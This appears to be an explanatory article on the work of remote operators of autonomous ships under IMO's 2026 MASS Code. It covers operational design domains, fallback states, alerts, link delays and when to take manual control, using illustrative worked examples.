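# Remote operators of autonomous ships: knowing the operating limits and taking manual control

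## The remote operator's job and the rules that define it

A remote operator supervises or steers a ship from a workplace ashore. Some of these ships still carry a crew, and the operator looks after one or two functions. Others have no one aboard, and the bridge crew works at screens in an office, possibly in another country. In both cases software does much of the work, so the operator's job depends on knowing the conditions in which each automated function works reliably and taking manual control when a function fails or those conditions no longer hold.

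The main rules are in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. The code is voluntary for governments for now, but IMO plans to make it binding, and its terms are the ones worth learning.

### The ship, the centre and the people

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes a range from automation with a crew on board, through remote control with or without a crew, to ships that make their own decisions. According to the IMO Code's preamble, a ship is a MASS if it uses autonomous or remotely operated technology to supplement or replace work the onboard crew would otherwise do. Better automation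 alone does not qualify it.

The IMO Code also applies function by function, so it covers a single remotely operated function even if people on board handle all the others. A function is autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to choose its own control actions "under specified conditions". The operator has to know those conditions, which make up the function's operational design domain (ODD). The capabilities and limits of the whole ship are its operational envelope.

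A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*, a company announcement, describes one where certified master mariners pilot uncrewed vessels that survey routes for subsea cables. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026) describes operators at one control centre who monitor several uncrewed vessels on coastal surveillance in the Middle East and step in when necessary. He is an executive at Ocean Infinity, the company that does this work, so his account is good evidence of how the job is organised but not of how well it goes.

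The Code defines a remote operator as a qualified person employed or engaged to operate some or all of a MASS's functions from a ROC. This includes engineers who tend the machinery from ashore as well as navigators. Qualifications are judged against STCW, IMO's 1978 convention on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers, and its accompanying code. Remote operators should meet at least the STCW standard and also have training for remote work. The Singapore centre's pilots hold STCW certificates as masters of ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. But STCW was written when every ship had people on board, and an STCW certificate alone does little to show whether its holder can run a ship through a screen.

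The operator works under the master, who is in command. Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however automated the ship is. The master may work from a ROC only when nobody is on board, and should otherwise be on the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and a master taking over should first have enough time to learn the situation.

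Read literally, the rule about persons on board requires the master to be aboard even when a technician boards only to fix a radar. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the Code's chapter on rescue, which says that survivors picked up by a MASS should be able to talk to a ROC. If the ship had no crew, the master would still be ashore while the survivors were on board. The Code does not resolve this, and a company would be wise to settle it with its flag State (the country where the ship is registered) before the first voyage.

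### One function on a short voyage

A ship's mode of operation describes whether its functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. The mode can change during a voyage. Each ship should have a concept of operations (ConOps), a document that describes the ship and how its owner intends to use it. The ConOps should include the procedures and criteria for changing mode. It should also identify who or what performs and supervises each function, and where each of them is.

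The Code divides navigation alone into four such parts: voyage planning, situational awareness (perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and predicting what comes next), collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. Each may have its own mode. An invented example, covering only collision and grounding avoidance, is a small container ship that crosses a bay between two harbours with nobody on board.

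| Stage | Who avoids collisions | Who supervises | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving harbour | Remote operator, in the ROC | Master, in the ROC | The ship passes the breakwater |
| Open bay | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, in the ROC | A fishing fleet pushes traffic over the limit |
| Among the fishing boats | Remote operator, in the ROC | Master, in the ROC | Traffic falls below the limit and the operator gives the function back |
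| Rest of the bay | Navigation system, on board | Remote operator, in the ROC | The ship reaches the approach to the second harbour |

The change at the breakwater is routine. It happens at the same place on every crossing, so the operator can prepare for it. The change at the fishing fleet is a takeover, in which the operator assumes direct control of a function that the automation was performing. Its trigger can be just as definite, but nobody can specify beforehand exactly when it will happen. In its model for a ConOps, IMO suggests a traffic limit of the form "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles". If X is ten on this ship, an eleventh boat within that distance puts collision avoidance outside its limits, even if the system is still steering well.

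In the example, an operator who alters course to clear a trawler also takes over route execution, even though it is defined as a separate function, so the procedure has to specify what happens to the planned track in the meantime. Handing control back requires the same judgement about limits as taking it. If fog has come in while the operator was steering through the boats, traffic may be back under ten but visibility below its minimum, in which case the operator should keep control of the ship.

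The allocation in the table also depends on the latest version of the ConOps, which the company should re-evaluate whenever hardware, software, operations or management change on the ship or in the ROC. The limits an operator learned last year may therefore be out of date.

### The standing of the Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee (MSC) adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its 111th session, held from 13 to 22 May 2026 (IMO, 2026). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is non-mandatory, and nearly every provision uses "should".

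The International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the 1974 convention on the safety of life at sea, and their remote operations centres (ROCs). It applies to them only when the flag State's administration judges that complying with existing instruments is impracticable or insufficient. It excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) puts the lower limit at 500 gross tonnage. The adopting resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller MASS "as far as practicable", so whether the operator of a small uncrewed craft must follow it depends on the national authority.

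A non-mandatory code can still have consequences. The legal scholar da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the code's weight will depend on how administrations build it into approval, certification and safety management, and that this practice may shape what the industry regards as reasonable. That seems right, and it matters to anyone setting competence standards now. After an accident, a company whose operators fell short of a published international text will have to explain why, even if the text was not binding.

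The first step toward a binding version of the Code is an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how the Code works in use. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee agreed to the phase, but that the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for it. That discussion moved to the next session, MSC 112, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December 2026. The draft instructions for that session's working group include the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository.

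After that, the plan is to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO reports that several delegations at MSC 111 thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it. Since the evidence-gathering phase has no framework yet, 2032 is best treated as the earliest date the code could enter into force.

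Training rules will develop at the same pace. The committee agreed on three steps: the high-level provisions now in the Code, then guidance during the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards "at a later stage". In the meantime, those who train remote operators have principles to work from but have to write their own syllabus.

### What the operator must be able to do

Three IMO paragraphs on human oversight and control set out the core of the job. Under the first, II/8.7.1, anyone who manages a MASS's operations, whether on board or in a ROC, should have three abilities: to understand and interpret the system's output; to supervise the system and verify the decisions it initiates, "as appropriate"; and to intervene or override, "if required".

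On the bay crossing, understanding means reading the display correctly when it predicts that a trawler will pass 300 metres ahead, and knowing how far to trust that figure. Supervising means checking that the turn the system proposes is one a competent officer would make, and intervening means making a different turn. The two qualifiers leave much to the company. The Code does not specify who decides which system decisions an operator verifies and which go through unchecked.

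Paragraph II/8.7.2 states that operating a MASS without any human interaction has limitations, so the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over the responsibilities of autonomous functions". They should be able to do this without risk to the outcome of the task.

"Able" and "prepared" are different requirements. An operator's ability can be tested before the watch, but preparedness depends on the operator's condition at a given moment. An excellent ship handler who is deep in a phone call about another vessel is able but not prepared. "Always" covers even a function that has run for a year without trouble, which is the kind an operator stops watching. No takeover at sea is free of risk, so nobody could pass a test that took "without risk" literally. An assessor has to replace the phrase with something measurable, such as a minimum passing distance or a maximum deviation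 from the track.

Paragraph II/8.7.2 is hardest to satisfy when one person watches several ships. An operator can supervise four vessels on a quiet night but can probably steer only one of them by hand. If two need a takeover at once, the operator, however skilled, is no longer able to take over the second as the paragraph requires. IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but it lists adding a second MASS to a ROC as an example of a change that may call for reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. It also expects workstations that show alerts from several ships to have a means of passing one ship's alerts to a colleague, which helps only if a colleague is free.

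Paragraph II/8.7.3 adds that the human master should have the means to intervene when necessary in every mode of operation. An arrangement that makes the master responsible but provides no working way to intervene does not meet this provision. This is what da Luz calls a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to discharge it. He means gaps caused by design and organisation, such as a slow link or an unclear chain of command, but a gap in the person's own competence has the same effect.

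### Why both abilities deserve equal weight

The Code does not rank knowing the operating limits above or below taking manual control, and the word "equal" does not appear in these paragraphs. Treating the two as equals therefore requires an argument, which begins with two operators on the bay crossing.

A crossing can end in the same collision whether the remote operator lacks practice at manual control or doesn't know the system's limits. One operator knows the limits by heart. She sees the fishing fleet early, counts the boats and takes over in good time, but then oversteers because she has rarely steered this ship manually and the picture on her screen lags behind the ship. Another operator handles ships well but does not know that the system's limit is ten boats. He watches it cope with eleven, then fifteen, and takes over only after it has turned into a closing gap.

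In general, a takeover succeeds only if the operator recognises the need in time and then controls the ship well. The chance of success is the first probability multiplied by the second:

P(success) = P(recognised in time) × P(controlled well, given recognition in time)

If an operator recognises 95 of every 100 such situations in time and handles 60% of those well, the operator succeeds in 57. The total would be the same with the two figures swapped. Perfecting the stronger skill would raise it only to 60, while bringing the weaker one up to 95% would raise it to about 90. These figures are invented, but with any figures, neither skill can make up for the lack of the other. If anything, the formula understates the harm of weak recognition, because it counts late recognition simply as failure and leaves out needless takeovers, which replace a working system with a person who has just picked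 up the controls.

IMO says remote operators should be able to know when conditions leave the ship's envelope, and under II/8.7.2 they should be ready to take over even on ships with good fallback states. There are reasonable arguments that an operator needs only one of these skills. If the automation detects when it is outside its limits, as IMO also says it should, the operator only has to respond to an alarm and steer. If a MASS that cannot stay within its envelope enters a predefined fallback state, as it should, an operator who spots the problem can let the ship stop or anchor and needs little ship-handling skill. Each argument is partly true of some ships, but both rely on a protective system working when something else on board has already gone wrong. A ship that stops among fishing boats is also not necessarily safer.

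Giving the two skills equal weight does not require equal training time. An experienced captain may need weeks on the software's limits and a few days on remote ship handling, while a drone pilot may need the reverse. But the skills should be marked separately, because an operator who scores 95 on limits and 40 on control averages 67.5 but should not be left in sole charge of a ship.

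## What the operator must know about the ship's operating limits

A ship has operating limits at two levels. Each function has an operational design domain (ODD), and the whole ship has an operational envelope. One function can leave its ODD while the ship stays inside its envelope, and this is often when the operator has to act.

An invented coastal cargo ship shows how the levels fit together. It has nobody on board. A navigation system avoids collisions, and an operator ashore can steer over a radio link. All the figures are illustrative:

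- Collision avoidance needs at least 1 nautical mile of visibility.
- Remote steering needs a link delay below 500 milliseconds.
- If the operator steers, the ship may sail at up to 8 knots in visibility down to 0.5 miles.

The first two limits belong to the ODDs of individual functions, while the third belongs to the envelope because it describes what the ship can still do when collision avoidance is no longer available.

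### The limits of one function

The IMO defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the "design range in which a system can operate as intended". The range covers external factors, such as weather, geography and available resources, and internal events, such as component failure or degradation. A radar fault can therefore put collision avoidance outside its ODD even on a clear, calm day.

On a MASS, a system failure can itself be an exit from the ODD, so the operator needs to check the ship's systems as well as the weather and traffic. This may seem odd to people who come to ships from self-driving cars. The car industry's standard vocabulary, SAE J3016, defines an ODD by operating conditions such as environment, geography and time of day. It also treats a system failure and an exit from the ODD as two separate reasons for a fallback, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on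 Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Some failures change a limit without disabling the function. Suppose the cargo ship has two radars, and collision avoidance may continue on one of them if visibility is at least 2 miles. If one radar fails when visibility is 1.5 miles, an operator who has memorised only the normal one-mile limit will leave collision avoidance running when it should be off.

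IMO wants each ODD to rest on a risk assessment but gives no figures. A worked example comes from B ZERO, a project to let a crewed ship sail for eight hours with nobody on watch on the bridge. Ugé and Hochgeschurz, in *Learning to Swim*, set out its preliminary ODD, which has 15 factors. These are some of them:

| Factor | Limit | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Evaluates |
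| Wind | Beaufort 8 or more | Takes over the watch |
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Evaluates |
| Close approach, own ship must give way | Within 1.5 miles, in 12 minutes or less | Evaluates |
| Traffic density | "Heavy", still to be defined | Takes over the watch |
| System failure | Any one of 12 systems, including radar, GPS and steering gear | Takes over the watch |

When a limit calls for the officer to evaluate, the officer comes to the bridge, looks at the situation and may leave the system in control. At Beaufort 8, the officer must take over from the system. The operator therefore needs to know the response each limit requires as well as the limit itself.

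The B ZERO partners based these values on a literature search, a questionnaire answered by six of them and two workshops. Five of the 15 factors still lacked a complete figure. The numbers are informed judgements more than measured points of failure, and nobody should apply them to another ship.

The partners also agreed that the master should be able to adjust limits such as visibility and wind to suit the ship and crew. This is sensible, but an operator coming on watch then has to know the current setting as well as the default. Under the IMO Code, a master could presumably tighten a limit freely. Loosening one past its approved value would change the ConOps, so the company would have to repeat part of the risk assessment.

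### From a degraded state to a contingency plan

The envelope should indicate the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely, including in every reasonably foreseeable degraded state. It covers the sailing area, traffic, connectivity, weather and how people and systems divide the work. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) describes it as the combined capabilities of the automation and the people involved, so the operator is part of the envelope. If the only person able to steer the cargo ship leaves the desk, nobody can use the 0.5-mile limit, and in practice the ship needs a full mile again.

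Fog now reduces visibility to 0.8 miles, which puts collision avoidance outside its ODD. The ship is still inside its envelope because the operator can steer it at up to 8 knots. It is therefore in a degraded state, and the operator takes over and slows the ship. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that a transfer like this is designed into the system and does not count as a fallback.

Then the link delay rises to 900 milliseconds, which puts remote steering outside its ODD as well. Neither the operator nor the navigation system can now steer within limits, so the ship is outside its envelope and should enter a fallback state. On this ship, that means stopping and holding position with its thrusters. A fallback state is not necessarily safe. IMO says only that it should not result in an intolerable risk.

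Neither change would have done this alone:

| Visibility | Link delay below 500 ms | Link delay of 500 ms or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile or more | Normal operation, either can steer | Degraded state, navigation system steers |
| 0.5 to 1 mile | Degraded state, operator steers at up to 8 knots | Outside the envelope, fallback state |
| Below 0.5 miles | Outside the envelope, fallback state | Outside the envelope, fallback state |

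An operator must know how the two limits of the operational design domain (ODD), visibility and link delay, combine, as well as what each one is. When visibility is down to 0.8 miles, the ship stays within the ODD only if the link delay stays low, so a rise in delay that would be a nuisance on a clear day becomes urgent.

It is debatable whether a ship with good visibility but a slow link is within its operating limits. The navigation system is working within its own limits, but the operator could not properly take over steering if it failed. Under paragraph II/8.7.2, operators should always be able to take over. A cautious company would limit how long the ship sails this way.

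The last problem is the tidal stream, which is running at 3 knots when the thrusters can hold the ship against only 2. The ship drifts at 1 knot towards a shoal half a mile away and will reach it in 30 minutes. IMO expects the company's contingency plan to take effect when a ship deviates from its envelope beyond a predefined fallback state. Here the plan is to drop the anchor, warn nearby ships and call a tug. Anchoring gear should work autonomously or remotely in fallback states and emergencies, and a link too slow for steering may well be fast enough for the command to drop the anchor. Until the anchor holds, the ship is in what the Code calls an unsafe state, outside its envelope and not in a fallback state.

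The tide was predictable, so the operator could have known before the fog arrived that the ship's only fallback would not work at that hour. Brettin and colleagues describe the same problem on the road. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (ODD), a remote operator guides it through, and the link degrades halfway. The automation can't make a proper emergency manoeuvre because it is outside its ODD, and the operator can't make one because the link has degraded.

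In a preprint on road vehicles, they propose limiting remote operation to conditions in which the vehicle can still carry out such a manoeuvre by itself, using a dedicated system. By that rule, the operator of the cargo ship should have anchored while the link was still good instead of pressing on at 0.8 miles with a 3-knot tide running. IMO's text similarly expects a ship in normal operation to have at least two independent fallback states ready at every moment, if its risk assessment calls for them. The operator should therefore also know the limits of the fallback state, and check them before needing it.

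The Code uses "fallback state" inconsistently. Paragraph II/9.6.2 says systems should handle failures and "continue operating at a reduced performance level (fallback state)". By the Code's definitions, however, a ship at reduced performance inside its envelope is in a degraded state, and a fallback state begins only when the ship cannot stay inside. The cargo ship doing 8 knots in fog would therefore be in a fallback state under II/9.6.2 but not under the definitions. Perhaps II/9.6.2 refers to single systems and the definitions to the whole ship. Still, an operator who hears "fallback" from a colleague has to know whether the ship is sailing slowly or has abandoned its passage. Companies would do well to follow the definitions when writing procedures and alarm texts.

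### What to know by heart and where to find it

Paragraph II/8.3.2.1 lists what the design documents for an ODD should include, and the list converts easily into things an operator should be able to state for each function. For collision avoidance on the cargo ship, the answers might look like this:

| What the operator should be able to state | Answer for collision avoidance | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
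| Limits | 1 mile of visibility with both radars, 2 miles with one | Design documents |
| Conditions for activation | At least one radar and the camera working, approved voyage plan loaded | Design documents; ConOps for changes of mode |
| Foreseeable malfunctions | Loss of a radar, salt on the camera lens | Design documents |
| Own share of the task | Supervise; steer when visibility is below the limit | MASS Record, item 1.4.1; task allocation summary |
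| What follows a breach | Operator steers at up to 8 knots; failing that, the ship holds position; failing that, it anchors | MASS Record, items 1.4.2 and 1.5 |

The second row needs some interpretation because the Code's phrase is "capabilities and limitations to be accomplished before activation", and a limitation cannot be accomplished. The only sensible reading is that the phrase means a list of preconditions for switching the function on.

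The MASS Record is a form attached to the ship's safety certificate. A copy should accompany the certificate of each ROC, so the operator should have one at hand. Item 1.4.1 shows, for each phase of the voyage and each mode, who or what performs a function, who supervises it, and where they are. Item 1.4.2 gives the environmental, geographical and operational limits, including any that differ between normal and degraded states. Item 1.5 gives the conditions for entering each fallback state, the response, the order if there are several, and the contingency plans.

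The form has no field for the ODD of each function, which is a serious gap for the operator. On the cargo ship, the Record would contain the ship's 0.5-mile limit, but the 1-mile limit on collision avoidance would appear only if someone had entered it as a variation. Otherwise it is in the design documents, which the company submits to the flag State's administration for approval and which an operator may never see. A one-page extract for each function would solve this, as long as somebody updates it whenever the design documents change.

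The ROC also has a Record, which lists the centre's own restrictions, such as the number of control stations, and the link's performance, including its delay. The operator needs both Records side by side, because a delay limit of 500 milliseconds leaves a comfortable margin if the link's delay is normally 150 milliseconds, but a worryingly small one if it is normally 450.

A third document, the task allocation summary, accompanies the MASS Record and describes how people and machines divide the tasks in "normal, abnormal and emergency situations". The Code does not define an abnormal situation, and its paragraph on safe manning includes degraded states in normal operation. A takeover in fog could therefore be classed as either normal or abnormal. The company should decide which applies before the voyage, because the operator's duties may differ between the two.

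Paragraph II/14.4.3 requires operators to know only the "type and purpose" of the documentation. An operator could meet this requirement by explaining that the Record contains the ship's limits, without being able to name one. The paragraph on familiarisation is more useful to an assessor because it covers the procedures, documentation and characteristics of the ship and the ROC that are relevant to the operator's routine or emergency duties. The answers in the table are almost certainly relevant to those duties.

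### Limits that nobody has written down

All of this assumes that somebody knows the limits, which Frizell and Weir (2024) doubt will always be the case in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. They write about highly autonomous warships, but the point applies generally. An autonomous system can adapt only so far, "whether or not these limits are known in advance". They add that a complex system can fail while working exactly as its programmers intended, because its designers made a false assumption. No component breaks in such a case, so a list of foreseeable malfunctions does not help.

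Some of the clearest examples at sea involve the meaning of what the ship detects. Conventional navigation software detects objects, tracks them and works out how to pass them, but *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not interpret a diver-down flag, a keep-out sign or a ship on fire. For example, the cargo ship might approach a dive boat on a clear day with a perfect link, so that every limit on the operator's list is satisfied. The navigation system would register a small stationary object and plan a course well clear of the boat but straight over the divers.

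Under paragraph II/8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets its ODD. Engineers can fit a sensor for visibility, but if the ODD includes the condition "no divers nearby", the system has no means of checking it. If the ODD does not mention divers, the system will correctly report that it is inside its ODD even when divers are nearby. The Code also provides for alerts when a critical system leaves its ODD, but the absence of an alert shows only that the listed conditions that the system can sense are within limits.

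Machine learning makes the operating limits harder to list. Christensen and colleagues note that the conditions a learned model can handle are implicit in its training data. Engineers know which pictures they trained the model on, but they cannot easily turn those pictures into a defined limit, such as one mile of visibility. They can, however, give the operator a list of the kinds of object the model has learned to recognise. For many ship detectors that list is short, and the operator should watch for anything missing from it.

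The way designers divide up the work can also hide a limit. Frizell and Weir warn that a system boundary drawn too narrowly may mask the need for an operator. For example, the function "avoid collisions with detected vessels" leaves out other jobs that a lookout does on an ordinary bridge, such as reading flags and listening when a fishing boat radios that its nets are out. If the task allocation summary gives these jobs to nobody, they fall by default to the remote operator, who may not know it. It therefore helps to check the summary for missing jobs.

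Frizell and Weir's conclusion goes further than calling for better lists of limits. Ideally, they would introduce automation only where it supports an operator who stays in control, or where nobody has to step in even if it fails. A ship run under the IMO Code can't choose the second option outright, because the Code expects people to be able to take over. A warship with battle damage is also a much worse case than a coaster in fog. But their objection still counts against any training course that presents the list of limits as complete.

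### How far margins and reports can help

Designers may not need to know exactly where a boundary lies if the ship stays well away from it. If the system works right up to the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), the operator has to be ready the instant the ship crosses that edge. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore propose confining the automation to a smaller part of the ODD, in which the operator still has time to take over when conditions change. They call this constrained autonomy.

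On the cargo ship, the system could hand over control at 1.5 miles of visibility instead of 1. If fog reduces visibility by a tenth of a mile per minute, the operator gains five minutes. The margin also protects against some problems that testing missed. For example, if collision avoidance starts to miss small boats at 1.2 miles, the handover still comes early enough.

A margin of this kind only works on a quantity that someone has chosen to measure, so a margin on visibility will not protect the divers. B ZERO dealt with conditions that would be hard to measure by ruling out whole stretches of the route in advance. Voyage planners mark as unsuitable any shallow waters, areas with vessel traffic services, dangerous areas and areas where bad weather is expected, and the officer has the watch there regardless of the system's readings. A company could do the same for dive sites and regatta courses.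 This would mean more hours of human steering, and Frizell and Weir observe that a system able to act alone in only a few situations does little to reduce the operator's workload.

Better software may cover some of the remainder. Christensen and colleagues tested a system in which a fast monitor flags unusual camera images. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together, then chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre for the ship to follow until the operator takes control. On 40 harbour scenes, the system outperformed rules that considered only geometry. Models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the slower models' ability to interpret the scenes.

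These results are encouraging, but the setting was easy. The vessel was a small research craft in a sheltered harbour, and in half of the scenes the researchers had used an AI image tool to add the fire or the sign. Newer models would probably recognise more. The more serious limitation is that the model chooses only after the monitor raises an alert, and the system does not guarantee that the monitor will raise one, so somebody still has to look at the picture.

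Besides situations inside and outside the ODD, B ZERO's scheme has a third category that is useful to a remote operator: unclear situations that a human has to judge. B ZERO uses the listed factors to determine when a situation is unclear. A remote operator should also be free to judge a situation unclear while every factor is within limits, and to take over because of an odd-looking flag without having to cite a number afterwards.

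Each such takeover is also evidence of where the limits really are. Ugé and Hochgeschurz describe defining an ODD as a repeated process in which developers change either the system or the ODD when the system behaves unexpectedly in a test. After delivery, the operators see the unexpected behaviour, and the company needs a way to hear about it. The Code does not fully provide one. Unexpected behaviour is not among the changes that call for a new look at the ConOps, because the ship is the same and only people's knowledge of it has changed. The safety management system should therefore make any unexpected behaviour within the listed limits a reason for review.

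Operators have to make such reports promptly because the company may delete a ship's logged data after 30 days, the minimum storage period set by IMO. If an operator mentions the dive boat six weeks later, the company may no longer have the data to show what the system did.

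## Recognising from ashore that a limit is near

On the coastal cargo ship described earlier, collision avoidance leaves its operational design domain (ODD) when visibility falls below 1 mile. The system may alert the operator ashore that this is about to happen, or the operator may notice first from the cameras, the radar, the traffic and the state of the link.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and describes two supervising roles. A backup operator evaluates the incoming information and decides whether to take over. A passive-control operator stands by until the system requests help. The passive role probably costs less to staff, but it depends entirely on the system detecting its own limits. For example, a system that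 cannot read a diver-down flag will not request help with it.

IMO's text fits the backup role better. Under III/18.2.4, remote operators should be able to know the status of the link, which systems they can control and from where, and when conditions on the ship or in the ROC deviate from the operational envelope. However, the last item concerns the whole ship, which is already outside the envelope by then. Chapter 13, on alerts, covers earlier warnings.

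### What an alert should contain

Paragraph 13.4.1.4 calls for an alert when a system critical to the ship's operation "exceeds or is about to exceed" its ODD. The same list includes alerts for entering a fallback state, being unable to enter one, equipment failures that remove redundancy, and faults in the ROC itself, such as a power failure.

The company has to decide what "critical" and "about to" mean. A camera that only helps to detect small boats could easily be left off a list of critical systems. The simplest way to define "about to" is with an early threshold, like the earlier margin on visibility, but this gives less notice the faster the fog thickens. An alert based on the trend would give more consistent notice, but would also produce false alerts whenever a passing patch of fog makes the trend look steeper than it is.

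The alerts should follow Bridge Alert Management, IMO's existing standard for ships' bridges, which ranks them, from highest to lowest, as emergency alarm, alarm, warning or caution. Paragraph 13.4.1.4 does not rank the ODD alert. It would be reasonable to give a warning as the function nears its limit and an alarm once it has crossed the limit and somebody has to steer. Abnormal situations that concern more than one MASS should always trigger an alarm, for example when a fog bank puts two ships outside their normal limits.

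An alert should also give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. If one of the cargo ship's two radars fails and the message reads only "Radar 2 failure", the operator has to remember that the visibility limit has changed. A better message would include the failure, the new limit, the current visibility and the action, such as taking over steering.

This failure also shows how an alert can reach the wrong person. Other stations may display an alert, but only the operator in charge of the task concerned should acknowledge or silence it. A broken radar is the engineer's task, so she acknowledges the alert and starts looking for the fault. The navigator, whose visibility limit has just doubled, may see only a line of text on a side screen. The navigator needs a separate alert about collision avoidance. IMO prefers one alert per situation "if practicable",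 but here two people have to act.

The absence of alerts is harder to interpret ashore than on a bridge, because an alert may have failed to arrive. A signal sent by the ship every few seconds, with an alarm in the ROC if the signal stops, reveals a lost connection but not a monitor that has misjudged the situation. Under the Code, the means of detecting a fire and the means of confirming it should be independent of each other. The Code's paragraph on ODDs has no such provision, so a system that is performing poorly may also be the one assessing its performance. The operator then has to provide the independent confirmation through a screen.

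### What the operator no longer feels, hears and sees

In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis on uncrewed ships, Lynch (2025) points out that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on technology. Some of those cues warn that a limit is near.

An officer on the bridge feels the ship begin to roll before looking at any instrument, but an operator ashore reads the roll from an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. The operator may also see the horizon tilt in the camera picture, unless software stabilises the picture and keeps the horizon level. IMO expects alerts when the ship's motions exceed thresholds based on its envelope, but the limit for a single function, such as B ZERO's 10° of roll, may be lower than the limit for the ship.

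Sound matters most in fog, when the first sign of another ship may be its whistle. The collision regulations require a lookout by hearing as well as sight. Microphones can relay the sound ashore, but a desk loudspeaker may not preserve its direction, and nobody can listen usefully to four ships at once.

The operator's view is also limited to what the camera covers. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a simulator for supervising the Norwergian ferry milliAmpere2 from ashore, which shows the view from the ferry's camera position with speed and heading overlaid. An officer on board can turn round or walk out to the bridge wing, and tends to notice a boat moving at the edge of vision. A camera with a 60° field of view covers only a sixth of the horizon, so an operator relying on it alone can't see a boat in the rest.

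More cameras help only if the picture stays large enough to show small boats. With a 60° field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about a metre at a distance of 1 nautical mile, so a five-metre boat is about five pixels long. If the company fits the whole horizon into one image of that width, the boat is less than a pixel long.

A flat picture also makes distances hard to judge, so a small boat nearby can look like a larger one further off. This is a smaller problem in open water, because even an officer on board takes distances from the radar there. It matters more close to a quay or a pilot boat, and with small craft that return a weak radar echo.

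The UK's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* has competences that match these losses. In the table, the last column condenses its criteria.

| What changes ashore | How it can hide a limit | UK item | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and sound arrive through instruments | Heavy rolling or a fog signal goes unnoticed | 1.13 | Identify how own situational awareness may suffer |
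| The view is flat and has edges | A boat is outside the picture, or closer than it looks | 4.11 | Recognise when sensor information is unreliable or inaccurate |
| A sensor is dirty or failing | Salt on the lens hides small craft | 4.09 | Identify when a sensor or its display is in a degraded state |
| The picture is late, coarse or frozen | The traffic looks lighter or further off than it is | 4.10 | Identify when the link is affecting the sensors and own awareness |
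| The link is slowing or narrowing | Remote steering is nearing its own limit | 2.07, 2.15 | Identify the effect on the ship's functions, monitor it and follow the procedure |
| Two sources disagree | The operator believes the wrong one | 1.12 | Assess information critically before acting, and recognise when it is not fit to act on |

The criteria for 4.11 add that the operator "does not take action based on scanty information". This echoes the collision regulations, which forbid *assumptions* based on scanty information, but the change from "assumptions" to "action" is unfortunate. An operator whose picture breaks up among fishing boats should often slow down at once, and an examiner who took the criterion literally could fail her for acting on scanty information. A sensible examiner would instead fail an operator who held course and speed because the last clear picture showed nothing ahead.

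### How the link distorts the picture

Take a two-second delay on a ship making 12 knots. One knot is 0.514 metres a second, so the ship moves at about 6.2 metres a second:

distance = 6.2 m/s × 2 s ≈ 12 m

The ship is therefore 12 metres further ahead than the picture shows. If another vessel approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap is about 25 metres smaller than it looks. This error hardly matters in open water, where ships pass half a mile apart, but it could be the whole safety margin alongside a quay.

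On the cargo ship, a two-second delay is four times the limit for remote steering. An operator who is only watching may not notice it, because the ship still moves smoothly on the screen when the delay is steady. The operator can see the delay by comparing an onboard clock shown in the picture with a clock beside the screen in the ROC.

Delays that differ between sensors are more confusing than a delay that is the same for all of them. Radar data use little bandwidth and may arrive a second or more before the video. If the display marks radar targets with boxes on the camera picture, a boat's box then appears beside the boat instead of on it. The operator might suspect a faulty radar or conclude that there are two boats.

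When the link to the ship has little capacity, the video usually degrades first because it needs the most. If compression reduces the image from 1,920 to 640 pixels across, a five-metre boat a mile away is only one or two pixels long, which is too small to see on a choppy sea. The operator sees a slightly blurred picture of a sea that looks empty. If the video freezes, the sea still looks empty, and it looks calmer than it is because the waves in the picture have stopped moving.

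IMO expects the ConOps to include a scheme for which data take priority when link capacity falls. The operator has to know this scheme, which UK item 2.14 covers. If alerts and radar come first and video last, blurred video is an early sign that the link is losing capacity, and the operator should stop using the camera to count small boats. Under item 2.11, the operator stops the job when the ship needs more bandwidth than is safely available.

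### Checking a limit without waiting for an alert

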